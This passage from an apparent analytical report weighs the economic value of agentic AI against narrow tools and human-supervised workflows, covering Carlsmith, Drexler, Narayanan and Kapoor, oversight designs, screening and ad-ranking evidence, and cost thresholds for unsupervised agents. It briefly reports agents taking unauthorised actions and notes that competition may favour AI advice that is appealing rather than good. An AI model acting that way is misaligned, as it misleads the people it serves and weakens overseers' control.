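| Plan | Predicted change in earnings | Chance that the judges approve |
|---|---|---|
| Cut prices to win back customers | +$4 million | 97% |
| Buy the supplier | +$9 million | 93% |
| Fix prices with a competitor | +$20 million | 1% |

A short rule then picks the most profitable plan with at least a 90% chance of approval, which is to buy the supplier. The fourth system divides the purchase into valuing the supplier, arranging a loan and drafting an offer, and sends each task to a specialised service.

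None of the services is trying to raise the company's earnings. The predictor would forecast a loss as readily as a profit, and the generator only writes plans, which Carlsmith doesn't count as agentic planning. But if new data cut the predicted gain from the purchase to $2 million, the rule would select price cuts instead. Anyone could predict that switch by assuming that the whole arrangement seeks high earnings within the law, which is all Carlsmith's definition of planning requires. He stresses that the designers intended the arrangement to plan.

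The example refutes the claim that dividing strategic work into specialised services removes the need for planning, because the planning now happens in how the services are combined. The example does not refute Karnofsky's claim, because the rule for choosing is a separate step. The company could remove that step, show the table to the board and let the directors decide.

If the directors would never have thought of buying the supplier, the systems that search for plans and score them are worth up to $5 million more than the price cut. The directors get all of this value from the displayed table. Letting the rule choose for them saves perhaps an afternoon of their time on a purchase that will take months. In this case, most of the value comes from the search for a good plan, and very little comes from letting the AI make the final choice. Letting it make the many smaller choices involved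 in carrying out the purchase would save much more time, because making them all would keep a person busy for weeks.

Drexler replies to such arguments that a system of services can do what people hoped a general agent would do without being one. He argues that such a system is not equivalent to a single agent maximising a single measure of success, even if each part is rational. Different services can have different limited objectives and can compete with or check one another. He also accepts that a full set of services would include one that coordinates the others and gives the user a single point of contact.

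This argument addresses fears about a single all-powerful agent better than it addresses the economic question. A coordinating service that chooses the steps and has other services carry them out is an agent in the ordinary commercial sense, whatever its internal design. In 2023 Drexler expected the most versatile services to interpret what people want, direct other models and work much like a general agent. He and Carlsmith may therefore be predicting similar products. Drexler also concedes that "there is no bright line between agents and non-agents", and warns that connected services could develop unintended agent-like behaviour.

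Carlsmith and Drexler disagree more clearly about who will make the decisions. Carlsmith notes that people can fill some roles in a modular system, but expects pressure to automate those roles too. He adds that including a person may make no difference if their part doesn't meaningfully constrain what the system does. Drexler argues that competition gives companies little incentive to hand strategic decisions to AI, and that human oversight need not slow AI research much. Drexler's position seems stronger for decisions like buying a supplier, because making the choice takes so little of the total time. Carlsmith's applies better to work that requires small choices every few seconds.

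### The work that is too rare for its own service

A second reply is that specialised services will do the common tasks well, but a system able to learn almost any task would capture the remaining value. Carlsmith suggests that most useful tasks may lack large training datasets, which would lend some support to this reply.

The force of the reply depends on how often people need each task. Building a specialised service costs more than asking a general system to do the job, so the service has to earn back the difference through better or cheaper work:

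*Break-even number of uses = extra development cost / advantage per use*

If a specialised service costs an extra $200,000 to develop and each use is worth $2 more, it pays for itself after 100,000 uses. A popular translation service would reach that number quickly, but a service for handling one factory's dispute with its landlord never would. Most kinds of task could be this rare even if the common kinds accounted for most of the money, and none of these arguments establishes how the value divides between common and rare tasks.

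Drexler responds that automation will make development cheap. If the extra cost falls to $2,000, the same service breaks even after 1,000 uses, and many rarer tasks become worth specialising in. Services can also share what they learn. Drexler gives the example of a manufacturer that can pool the experience of its self-driving cars and update them all at once. A fleet of a thousand cars gathers experience a thousand times as fast as one car, and each car bears only a thousandth of some of the costs. An agent that learned alone on the job would be at a disadvantage. Pooling experience works less well for knowledge that is useful in only one place, such as which of a factory's managers must agree before anything changes, or for knowledge that companies refuse to share with competitors.

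The reply also supports general systems more than it supports agents, because a general system need not act. A language model that only answers questions can give advice about the landlord, the factory and thousands of other unusual problems. In that case, the general learner captures the leftover value as a tool. An agent adds to this only if the task is rare and also takes so many steps that having a person carry them out is expensive.

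Moving a company's only warehouse is a task of this kind. Suppose a language model drafts the plan, and a manager then spends five minutes on each of 200 messages and bookings. That takes about 17 hours, which at $40 an hour comes to roughly $670. An agent that does everything unsupervised can save at most that amount, because the manager could get the same plan from the language model. If one wrong booking would leave the staff idle for a day, costing $4,000, the agent's saving disappears once it is about 17 percentage points more likely than the manager to make that mistake.

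## The case for keeping humans in charge of AI workflows

The manager who has to move a warehouse can let an agent plan the move and write all 200 messages, and check only the 20 bookings that could leave the staff idle. At five minutes each, these checks cost about $67 of the manager's time, so the company still saves $600 of the $670, before paying for the agent. Some researchers expect most valuable AI work to look like this, with AI planning and acting while people set the goals, approve the important steps and answer for the results.

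### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out a detailed version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They class AI with electricity and the internet as a "normal" technology, by which they mean that it will take decades to transform the economy and that people and organisations will stay in control of it. They expect that even when AI is far more advanced, a growing share of human work will consist of specifying what AI should do and controlling how it does it.

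Proponents of human control cite factory work as a precedent. Machines took over most manual tasks, and factory workers now spend much of their time monitoring assembly lines, programming robots and dealing with breakdowns. Specifying a task can also take more effort than it seems to. When a firm hires a contractor to write software, describing exactly what it wants is often a large part of the project, and the firm would still have to do this if an AI agent wrote the code for almost nothing.

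Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to drive most of this change, because poorly controlled AI will be "too error prone to make business sense". Their example is self-driving cars. Waymo deployed cautiously and became the leader in safety, while Uber had to sell its self-driving unit and Cruise fell behind after losing its licence. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute much of the difference to safety, but they compare only four companies. Waymo's cars also carry passengers with nobody approving each turn, so its success suggests that careful testing and gradual deployment help a company succeed, but not that human approval of each action does.

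In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Kapoor, Narayanan and Stephan Rabanser propose measuring reliability separately from accuracy, since an agent with a good average score may still behave inconsistently. According to *AI's Reliability Gap*, a commentary on the paper, they found that reliability lagged far behind accuracy. GPT 5.5 committed medium- or high-severity safety violations, such as failing to protect personal data or taking unauthorised actions, on 6% of tasks and Claude Opus 4.7 on 12%, though both models now have successors. Few banks would accept such rates, but the figures don't show how many violations a human reviewer would have caught.

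The market argument also depends on companies paying for their own mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that companies in industries such as meatpacking and steamboats neglected safety because other people suffered the harm, and they want regulation to prevent this. If an AI's mistake costs $1,000 but customers bear $900 of it, the company has only a tenth of the financial incentive to prevent it that it would have if it bore the full cost.

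Narayanan and Kapoor present their view as both a forecast and advice about how people should treat AI. They have continued to apply it as agents have improved. In June 2026 they published the essay *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*. In a conference keynote the next month, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan argued that the framework is correct and useful unless there is a discontinuity in AI progress.

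### How people can oversee fast work

People can oversee an AI workflow without approving every step. In Chapter 24 of his report, Drexler distinguishes three ways people can be involved in research. Participation means acting inside the process, which may then have to wait for them. Guidance means setting objectives and judging results. Monitoring means watching for danger, for example in resource use or the capabilities of finished components, so that people can intervene. Guidance and monitoring can happen outside the main process, so they need not delay it.

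Suppose AI systems test a thousand ways of training a model each day. If a researcher has to approve each test, the tests wait for the researcher. If the researcher instead chooses a goal, such as using less electricity, and reviews the best results every Friday, the tests can run all week.

Drexler makes this claim only about basic AI research, because a better algorithm need not affect anybody until someone puts it in a product. He explicitly sets aside applications that act on the world, and expects many of them to need extensive human involvement during development. This restriction matters because mistakes caught late usually do more harm outside a laboratory. A researcher whose tests go wrong loses a few days of computing, but a shop whose agent orders too much fish on Monday can't send it back on Friday. Even research may need closer supervision if the AI systems doing it have internet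 access, since they could affect other people's computers before anyone releases a product.

Drexler divides decisions that affect the world directly into tactical and strategic ones. He expects competition to give AI direct control of tactical actions such as guiding missiles and trading shares, where delay can cause losses. Strategic decisions leave people time to compare options, and a strategy can authorise a fast response in advance. His example is US nuclear strategy, which planners revised over decades even though it provides for an immediate counterstrike. Similarly, a company's directors could spend a month deciding when its security software may disconnect a computer, and the software could then respond to an intruder within a second.

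Some human involvement adds value in itself. Drexler argues that oversight of design work is part of the design process, because its purpose is to get people what they want. A client who rejects an architect's floor plan, for example, is helping to design the house. Drexler also expects AI systems to ask for advice when they predict that people will care about a choice but aren't sure people will approve of it.

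People who choose between options suggested by an AI still depend on how the AI describes those options. Drexler warns that competition may favour systems whose advice is appealing rather than good. An executive could then approve every major decision and still have little control over the company.

### Fixed workflows when the steps are known

People can also stay in charge by setting the AI's steps in advance. In *Building Effective AI Agents*, a guide for businesses, Anthropic explains that a firm using a fixed sequence can map the whole process, estimate its cost and trace faults by examining each stage. The firm also gets a clear record for auditors, which suits regulated work such as compliance checks.

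An insurer's workflow might read a claim form, look up the policy, calculate the payment and write a letter. If each stage makes one model call that costs two cents, a thousand claims will cost $80. If a customer receives ten times too much, an engineer can compare the output of each stage and find that the workflow misread $1,900 on the form as $19,000. The engineer can then correct that stage and recheck the other claims that went through it. The model may still make unpredictable mistakes, but the engineer knows where to look for them.

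An agent might use three model calls for one claim and forty for another, so the insurer could learn the average cost only from experience. After a mistake, the engineer would have to reconstruct what the agent did and why. Anthropic notes that this requires a record of the agent's prompts, the information it retrieved and the sequence of decisions it made.

Fixed workflows are less flexible, as with the restocking script that had no step for a dairy without milk. Anthropic advises against fixed sequences for work that requires backtracking or repeated attempts, and recommends agents when nobody can predict how many steps a problem will take. This advice comes mostly from experience with customers, not from controlled comparisons. In its earlier post on agents, Anthropic reported that the most successful of the dozens of teams it had worked with used simple, composable patterns instead of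 complex frameworks.

A firm can also put agents inside a fixed workflow. Anthropic's guide describes a company that automates its data analysis this way. One agent works out what kind of analysis a request needs, another prepares the data, and a third does the analysis or refers a difficult request to a human data scientist. The results go either straight to whoever asked for them or to a senior analyst for review. The designers fix the order of the stages and the points where people step in, but each agent can plan its own part.

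### Supervised AI can still plan

A firm that keeps people in charge may still want AI that plans. Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a tool, but they mean more than software that gives answers. They accept that AI capabilities are likely to increase indefinitely, and the controls they discuss include making agents' activity visible to people and having AI refer uncertain or risky decisions to a human operator. These controls only make sense for AI that acts. Their view therefore leaves room for very capable agents. A participant in *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, reads Narayanan as imagining gradual progress towards AI that could run a whole company without human input, though that probably goes too far, since he and Kapoor expect people to keep control.

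It is therefore consistent to think that valuable work needs both planning and human control. Good oversight could even increase demand for AI that plans, because a firm that can catch an agent's mistakes can trust it with more valuable work.

The arguments for human control weaken the claim that firms will remove people from AI workflows, but they barely affect Carlsmith's claim that firms will have strong incentives to deploy systems that plan.

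### When people become the bottleneck

Human review gets harder to justify as AI gets faster and better. By Amdahl's law, it takes up a growing share of the total time as everything else speeds up. If a coding agent goes from two changes a day to fifty, and each takes half an hour to review, the reviewing grows from one hour a day to 25, which is full-time work for more than three people. The Swedish research institute RISE argues in *The Control Room for Agentic AI* that the bottleneck is now people's ability to understand enough of what is happening to make good decisions, rather than production capacity.

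The comparison with factories is weaker when checking the work takes expertise. Someone watching an assembly line can see that a bottle has no cap without knowing how to make bottles, but reviewing thousands of lines of code takes much of the skill needed to write them. If the agent becomes much better than its reviewers, their changes may also make the results worse, as human moves eventually did in advanced chess.

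Narayanan and Kapoor consider human approval of every action an extreme form of oversight that greatly reduces the benefits of automation. As a result, they argue, either the reviewer starts approving actions without checking them or a less safe competitor wins. The second possibility seems to conflict with their claim that poorly controlled AI makes no business sense. Both can be true if approving every action costs more than the mistakes it prevents, but having no control costs even more.

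They therefore prefer periodic audits and monitoring that calls in a person when a system behaves unexpectedly. They also suggest giving a system access only to what its task requires, making its actions reversible where possible, and installing circuit breakers that stop it when it crosses a safety threshold. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), which draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, describes a similar mix of practices, in which people can set an agent's task and permissions before it starts, monitor it as it works, and audit what it did afterwards. The researchers consider each practice necessary but limited. Oversight also requires people to know what the system can do, see enough of what it is doing, and be able to change its behaviour in time.

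For example, suppose an agent handles 1,000 refunds a day and a person needs three minutes to check one. Checking them all would take 50 hours. The firm could instead divide them like this:

| Refunds | Number per day | Human check | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above $500 | 20 | Before payment | 1 hour |
| Agent is unsure | 30 | Before payment | 1.5 hours |
| Random sample of the rest | 50 | After payment | 2.5 hours |
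| All others | 900 | None | 0 hours |

This cuts the reviewing by 90% but lets more mistakes through. If the agent gets 1% of the 950 routine refunds a day wrong, it makes about 95 mistakes in ten working days. The sample will contain about five of them, enough to roughly estimate the error rate and perhaps reveal a pattern. The other 90 go unnoticed. If each costs $30, the firm loses $2,700, much less than the $9,000 it would cost to check the remaining refunds at $20 an hour. If each costs $300, the loss is $27,000, and checking everything is probably better.

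Sampling also protects poorly against rare disasters. A sample of about 5% has about a 5% chance of including a single catastrophic payment, and the reviewer would find it after the money had gone. A limit that people set in advance, such as the $500 threshold, works better against such mistakes.

Having people review only samples and exceptions answers the complaint about speed, but 90% of the refunds then take effect without anyone looking at them. People still set the agent's goals and limits and can stop it. "Humans in charge" can therefore describe a business where people spend five hours overseeing work that would take 50 hours to check in full.

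How much human review a firm should keep depends on the agent's reliability, the cost of a review, the share of errors a reviewer catches and the loss from a missed error. If checking a refund costs $1, the agent is wrong 1% of the time and the reviewer catches 80% of its errors, the check is worthwhile only if an error would cost more than $125. If the agent's error rate falls to 0.1%, that threshold rises to $1,250. Checking routine work therefore becomes less worthwhile as agents improve, but even a very reliable agent may need a person's approval for a decision that could cost the firm millions.

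## What narrow, non-agentic AI earns and saves

Firms used AI to choose adverts, block stolen cards and plan delivery routes long before they could give tasks to AI agents. These narrow systems usually output a score, a ranking or a forecast, and a person or a simple rule acts on it. Their record is the best available evidence of how much AI can be worth without agentic planning.

The table below covers five uses, from the strongest evidence of a gain to the weakest.

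| Use | What the system outputs | Who or what acts on it | Best evidence of a gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast screening | A risk score and marks on the scan | Radiologists read the scan | Randomised trial |
| Weather forecasting | The expected state of the atmosphere | Forecasters, businesses and the public | Comparison with a rival method and the actual weather |
| Advertising and ranking | The chance that a user will click, watch or buy | Software shows the top-ranked items | A few published online experiments, many company claims |
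| Delivery routing | An order of stops | A driver follows it | Company estimate |
| Payment fraud | The chance that a payment is fraudulent | Software blocks or allows the payment | Company claim |

### Breast screening

In standard Swedish breast screening, two radiologists read every scan. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of MASAI, a trial of whether AI could safely reduce this work. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard reading or to reading with AI support. The AI gave each scan a risk score, which determined whether one radiologist or two would read it, and marked suspicious areas for them.

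The trial randomly assigned women to AI-supported reading or double reading, so the two groups should otherwise have been alike. The clinics would have used double reading without the AI, so the trial compares the AI with the next best method, which is the right comparison for measuring added value.

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that the AI cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, a review, reports that about 90% of scans went to a single reader. This accounts for the saving, since reading 90% of scans once and 10% twice averages 1.1 readings per scan, 45% fewer than reading every scan twice.

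The AI-supported group did at least as well on the main cancer outcomes:

| Outcome | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers are those that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Lund University reports 12% fewer with AI, 82 against 93. That difference could easily be chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers designed the trial to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and it narrowly did. MASAI is therefore good evidence that AI can remove almost half of the reading without making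 interval cancers much more common, but weak evidence that it makes them rarer.

The higher sensitivity also needs some caution, because every cancer found at screening counts as a success, including any that would never have harmed the woman. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) points out that none of the trial's three analyses measured such overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

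Other studies mostly agree with MASAI, though they tested different arrangements. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026) describes ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study in which one radiologist plus AI found at least as many cancers as two radiologists. AI alone found 98% as many as the two radiologists, with a confidence interval of 93% to 104%. This suggests that a narrow system that doesn't plan could do at least the detection without a person. Danish and German programmes also found about one more cancer per 1,000 women with AI, but they did not assign it at random, so other differences may explain part of the gain.

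MASAI's 44% saving does not apply to every screening programme, because a clinic that already uses one reader has no second reading to save. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, a report on a British study, notes that the improvements depend on the AI tool and on how a programme fits it into its work. The price of the software, and perhaps some loss of skill, also count against the saving. Sánchez cites a colonoscopy study in which doctors working without AI found growths in 28.4% of patients before they began using AI routinely and in 22.4% afterwards. Because this was a before-and-after comparison, something other than AI use may have caused the fall.

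### Weather forecasts

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which supplies forecasts to national weather services, put a machine-learned system called AIFS into operation in February 2025. AIFS learned from decades of past weather, whereas a conventional forecast solves equations for the physics of the atmosphere. It takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago, predicts the state six hours ahead, and uses that prediction to forecast the next six hours.

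ECMWF said at the launch that AIFS outperformed the best physics-based models on many measures, by up to 20%, and used about a thousand times less energy to make a forecast. ECMWF was describing its own product, but claims about forecast accuracy are easier to check than most. The physics-based system still runs alongside AIFS, so anyone can compare both forecasts for the same day with the actual weather.

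AIFS accounts for only part of the value of weather forecasting. Its users would otherwise have had the physics-based forecast, so the value it adds is its improvement over that forecast. AIFS also depends on the older system to combine observations from satellites and weather stations into its starting conditions.

The amount of money saved by a 20% smaller forecast error also varies. An electricity company saves nothing on a day when it would buy the same amount of reserve power under either forecast, but it may save millions when the better forecast predicts a storm that the other one missed.

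### Advertising and ranking

Ranking models estimate what each user is likely to click, watch or buy, and software shows the items with the best scores. Companies measure a new model's value with a controlled online experiment, giving the model to a random share of users and comparing them with everybody else. Large platforms can detect very small gains this way because they have so many users.

In one such experiment, a change to how Google trained YouTube's recommender raised viewing time by 0.85% (Chen, Beutel, Covington and colleagues, *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*, 2019). More recent figures mostly lack such detail. Google said in 2025 that advertisers who switched on AI Max, a set of AI features for search adverts, typically got 14% more conversions (purchases or other actions the advertiser wants) at a similar cost.

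Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026) contains some of the largest recent claims. The company said that better models of its users, combined with its ad-ranking model, had raised ad clicks by 8.3% and conversions on Facebook by 15.7%. It didn't describe the test behind these figures, so outsiders can't tell exactly what it compared or how long the gain lasted. The figures also combine several changes, and single changes often have much smaller effects. Meta's largest single-release improvement to the ranking of Reels, its short videos, raised Instagram sessions by only 0.15%. AdExchanger's *Meta’s Q3 Was A Net Win Disguised As A Loss* reports that a unified ad model raised conversions from app adverts by nearly 3% in 2025.

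Some of the models that do these narrow jobs are themselves large or general. Meta now uses a large language model to classify every public Instagram post in Reels and the main feed by topic and tone. The unified ad model replaced several smaller ones. This is close to Drexler's 2023 description of developers adapting general models to particular jobs.

### Why revenue is not value

Meta earned $63.06 billion from advertising in the third quarter of 2026, according to ABP Live's *Meta Q3 Results 2026* (2026). AI chose most of what its users saw, but only part of this income counts as the value of narrow AI. If Meta went back to simpler ranking methods tomorrow, it would still have billions of users and many advertisers who want to reach them. The value of the AI is the income Meta would lose by making that change, minus what the AI costs.

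Revenue growth doesn't isolate that part either. Meta (2026) reported that it showed 10% more adverts in the third quarter than a year earlier and charged 14% more for each. Together, these increases account for nearly all of the 26% growth in its advertising revenue. A quarter earlier, it attributed rising prices to better ad performance, but also to economic conditions and exchange rates. Meta says AI already brings in "substantial incremental advertising revenue" but gives no figure.

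Income that passes through an AI product is also a misleading measure of the value the AI adds. Meta's automated advertising service, Advantage+, reached an annual revenue rate of more than $75 billion in 2026. Many of those advertisers would have bought adverts from Meta anyway and set them up by hand. For them, the service adds only the extra sales it brings and the labour it saves, which may be worth a small fraction of what they spend.

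A rough calculation shows how far a percentage gain can be from the money it brings in. Meta's advertising revenue in the second quarter was $59.4 billion, and 15.7% of that is $9.3 billion. But the 15.7% applies only to Facebook, and to conversions instead of revenue. Suppose that Facebook brings in half of the total, or $29.7 billion, and that running the better models costs $0.2 billion a quarter. The gain to Meta then depends on how much more advertisers spend when their adverts work better:

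| Rise in advertisers' spending | Extra revenue per quarter | Gain after running costs |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | −$0.2 billion |
| 4% | $1.1 billion | $0.9 billion |
| 15.7% | $4.0 billion | $3.8 billion |

In the middle row, revenue would have been $29.7 billion ÷ 1.04, or about $28.6 billion, without the improvement. The gain of $0.9 billion is about a tenth of the first estimate, but still large for a few changes to a ranking system.

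The calculation measures Meta's gain, which differs from the gain to the economy. In the top row, Meta loses money while its advertisers get 15.7% more sales for the same price. But if a shoe shop gets an extra customer who would otherwise have bought similar shoes across the road, the economy gains little. The calculation also uses Meta's previous AI as the baseline, so it gives the value of one improvement. All the AI in Meta's ranking must be worth more, though nobody outside the company can calculate how much more.

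### Acting without planning, and planning without acting

When somebody pays by card online, a fraud model estimates the chance that the payment is fraudulent, and software blocks the payment if the estimate exceeds a threshold. No person approves the decision, but the system does not need to plan, because people worked out the threshold beforehand.

Suppose a shop makes $10 of profit on a $100 order and loses goods worth $90 if the order is fraudulent. Accepting an order is profitable on average if the chance of fraud is below 10%. Once the shop has worked this out, the software only has to compare each order's estimated chance of fraud with 10%. It doesn't consider what the thief will try next or look for other ways to protect the shop.

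Stripe, a payments company, said in 2025 that a new model had raised its detection of "card testing" on large businesses from 59% to 97%. In card testing, criminals make many small payments to find out which stolen cards still work. This is a company claim about one type of fraud, and a detection rate doesn't show how many honest customers the model turned away. That number is hard to measure because the firm doesn't find out whether a blocked payment was fraudulent. It can learn this only by letting a random sample of suspicious payments through and accepting some losses.

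The total value of blocked payments is even less informative. Suppose the shop's software blocks $1 million of orders, of which $800,000 are fraudulent. The shop keeps goods worth $720,000 and loses $20,000 of profit on the honest orders, a net gain of $700,000. If its old rules would have stopped $600,000 of the same fraud without blocking any honest orders, they would have saved the shop $540,000, so the new software adds $160,000, less its price.

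Medicine has similar cases. Sánchez describes a system that diagnoses diabetic eye disease without a specialist checking its reading. In a trial with 900 people, it correctly identified 87.2% of those with the disease and 90.7% of those without it. In MASAI, too, the AI's decision to send a scan to only one reader took effect automatically. Removing a human check from a narrow system can therefore be valuable in itself, and a study of agents will overstate the value of planning if it doesn't separate the two gains.

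Delivery routing is the reverse case, because the software plans but does not act. A driver with 120 stops could make them in more than 10<sup>198</sup> different orders, and routing software searches for a short one. *UPS Optimizes Delivery Routes* (Holland, Levis and colleagues, 2017) describes the system that UPS built for about 55,000 drivers in the United States. The system cost more than $295 million to build and deploy, and the paper gives an expected saving of $300 million to $400 million a year. UPS employees wrote the paper, the saving was partly a projection, and the figures are too old to show what newer routing software would add.

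The UPS software uses a model of the roads to choose among possible routes, much as Carlsmith's traveller chooses a way to San Francisco. UPS could buy the plan separately because it was already paying drivers, who carry out the plan and deal with problems such as a locked gate or a flooded street. The saving therefore counts as value from a tool, but it doesn't show that delivery can be done without planning.

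Recommenders trained by reinforcement learning, such as YouTube's, are harder to classify, because they may not compare possible futures when they choose a video. A recommender that simulated a user's reactions to several evenings of videos and then chose the best one would clearly be planning.

The exact line between AI that plans and AI that doesn't matters little to the economic question. Even if YouTube's recommender counts as a planner, only its improvement over an ordinary ranking model should be attributed to planning. The 0.85% that Google's researchers measured doesn't capture that improvement, because both versions in their experiment used reinforcement learning.

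### From the value captured to the value that remains

These five uses show that AI can be valuable without agents. They also make it harder to defend the stronger claim that most of AI's current value requires agents, because the value these uses create is part of the total. They can't settle that claim, because adding up fewer scan readings, better storm forecasts and more clicks requires knowing what each is worth.

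The five uses are a poor sample for judging whether narrow systems will automate the rest of people's work in the same way. Firms applied narrow systems first where they had plenty of data and the task stayed the same, which is where such systems do best. According to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a radiologist in a screening programme may interpret hundreds of images a week, most of them without any sign of cancer. An advertising platform makes an enormous number of predictions a day and often learns within seconds whether the user clicked. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, was trained on a large public archive of known structures.

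The work people still do often lacks these conditions, as when a manager negotiates with a bankrupt supplier. A firm's success in automating its ten most repetitive tasks is weak evidence that it can automate its ten least repetitive ones.

Medicine offers a partial test, because researchers have tried AI on both kinds of work. Sánchez finds that AI helped doctors with bounded detection tasks. In one randomised trial of colonoscopy, doctors found a growth in 54.8% of patients with AI's help, compared with 40.4% without it. In a trial of open-ended diagnosis, where doctors had to make sense of a whole case, those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

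But GPT-4 working alone scored 92% in the same trial. The tool could apparently do much of the reasoning, yet the doctors gained little from it. This fits Branwen's argument that a person can make the result worse, but it doesn't show that the work needed an agent, because the model only had to answer questions about written cases. The trial is also only one study, of a model now several generations old. It is a reason not to assume that narrow systems' success will carry over to less bounded work, but it doesn't show whether a better tool, a better way of using the tool or an agent would fix the problem.

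Even a fixed task can change enough to make a narrow system unreliable. Sánchez cites an independent test of a model that hospitals were already using to detect sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The model gave a patient with sepsis a higher risk score than a patient without it only about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A system that learned from one set of patients may do badly with another, so someone has to check how well it works.

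The work that narrow systems have not taken over should not all be counted as a future market for agents. Some of it remains with people because the law requires a responsible professional or because customers want to deal with a person, and an AI's ability to plan removes neither obstacle. Some may also go to general models used as tools, such as chat assistants.

General models are also making narrow systems easier to build. Meta once would have needed a large set of labelled examples for each topic it wanted to recognise in a video, but a language model can already identify most topics without them. Narrow systems may therefore spread to tasks that previously had too little data. Agents may also help to build them. Meta says that agents based on language models already help its engineers to evaluate content and test changes to its rankings. If one of those changes raises advertising revenue,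 the income will come from a narrow system that an agent helped to improve.

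## The reliability at which an unsupervised agent becomes the cheapest option

Much of the work that narrow systems leave to people, such as settling a dispute over a late delivery, varies from case to case. A firm can give such a job to an employee, a supervised agent or an unsupervised one. Which option is cheapest depends largely on the agent's reliability, meaning the probability that it does the job acceptably.

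### Two thresholds

Let *H* be the cost of having a person do the job, *A* the agent's running cost and *R* the cost of reviewing its work. The agent succeeds with probability *p*. When it fails, a reviewer notices with probability *d*, the detection rate, and does the job again at cost *H*. A failure that nobody catches costs the firm *L*. The average cost per job is then:

*Person = H*

*Unsupervised agent = A + (1 − p)L*

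*Supervised agent = A + R + (1 − p)[dH + (1 − d)L]*

Review costs *R* on every job. When it catches a failure, it replaces a loss of *L* with a second attempt that costs *H*, so its average benefit per job is (1 − *p*)*d*(*L* − *H*). If *L* is greater than *H*, the firm should stop reviewing once this benefit falls below *R*, which happens when:

*p > 1 − R / [d(L − H)]*

If an uncaught failure costs no more than redoing the job, catching it saves nothing, so review never pays. A similar rearrangement shows when a supervised agent becomes cheaper than the person:

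*p > 1 − (H − A − R) / [dH + (1 − d)L]*

Suppose a person costs $400, the agent costs $10 to run, a review costs $60 and catches 90% of failures, and an uncaught failure costs $2,000.

| Reliability | Person | Supervised agent | Unsupervised agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | $400 | $462 | $1,410 |
| 60% | $400 | $294 | $810 |
| 80% | $400 | $182 | $410 |
| 95% | $400 | $98 | $110 |
| 99% | $400 | $76 | $30 |

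A supervised agent is cheaper than a person when its reliability is above about 41%, and an unsupervised agent is cheaper than a supervised one above about 95.8%. An agent that fails more often than it succeeds can therefore be worth using if somebody checks its work.

The firm gets most of the saving while it still reviews the agent's work. At 95% reliability, the supervised agent already saves $302 per job. Even if the agent were perfect, dropping review would save only the $60 that the review costs.

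The agent's running cost matters when the firm compares it with a person, but not when the firm decides whether to review its work, because the firm pays that cost either way. A cheaper model is therefore not in itself a reason to stop checking. The formulas also apply to a fixed workflow, since no term in them depends on planning. If a script can do the job for $30, the agent has to cost less than $30 to be the cheapest option.

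The formulas assume that the person's work is always right and that the reviewer never rejects good work, but neither assumption makes much difference here. If the reviewer wrongly rejects and redoes 5% of good results, the firm should drop review once the agent is 94.5% reliable, instead of 95.8%. If people get 5% of jobs wrong, their work costs $500 including the resulting losses, and the supervised agent becomes cheaper than a person at 34% reliability instead of 41%.

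### Why there is no single figure

The same agent can be reliable enough for one job and far too unreliable for another, because the thresholds depend heavily on the loss:

| Loss from an uncaught failure | Supervised agent beats the person above | Unsupervised agent beats the supervised one above |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | 20% | 33% |
| $2,000 | 41% | 95.8% |
| $20,000 | 86% | 99.7% |

If a failed job costs the firm $500, an unsupervised agent is the cheapest option even when it fails on 60% of jobs, but if a failed job costs $20,000, it isn't the cheapest even when it fails on only one job in 200.

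Higher thresholds are also harder to verify. To be 95% confident that an agent's reliability exceeds 95.8%, a firm needs about 70 consecutive jobs without a failure. For 99.7%, it needs about 880, and it has to check them more carefully than a reviewer who misses one failure in ten.

The threshold also depends on the cost of review. In the $2,000 example, the firm should keep reviewing until the agent is 97.9% reliable if a review costs $30, but only until it is 91.7% reliable if a review costs $120. The review cost should include any cost of waiting, so firms should stop reviewing urgent work at a lower level of reliability.

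Supervision is never the cheapest option if the cost of review, *R*, exceeds *d*(*H* − *A*)(1 − *H*/*L*), which is about $281 in the example. The firm should then switch directly from the person to the unsupervised agent at a reliability of 80.5%. At 81%, it would save $10 per job, but nearly one job in five would fail.

All these figures are averages, so they don't show the rare, very large losses. If one mistake could bankrupt a firm, it may be right to keep a reviewer even when that costs more on average.

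### What the thresholds look like with real costs

OpenAI's GDPval benchmark has measured values for some of these quantities. Experienced professionals in 44 occupations based its tasks on their own work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) estimated that an expert needed 404 minutes on average, or $361 at median wages, to complete one of the 220 public tasks. Assessing a model's attempt took an expert 109 minutes, or $86, so review cost almost a quarter as much as doing the work.

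The researchers calculated the cost of having an expert try the model once, review the result, and do the task personally if the result was not good enough:

*Cost = M + R + (1 − w)H*

Here *M* is the cost of running the model and *w* is its win rate, the share of tasks on which graders preferred its work to a human expert's. This is the supervised agent's cost with a detection rate of 100%, so *L* drops out.

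They also considered an expert who tries up to *n* times before giving up on the model:

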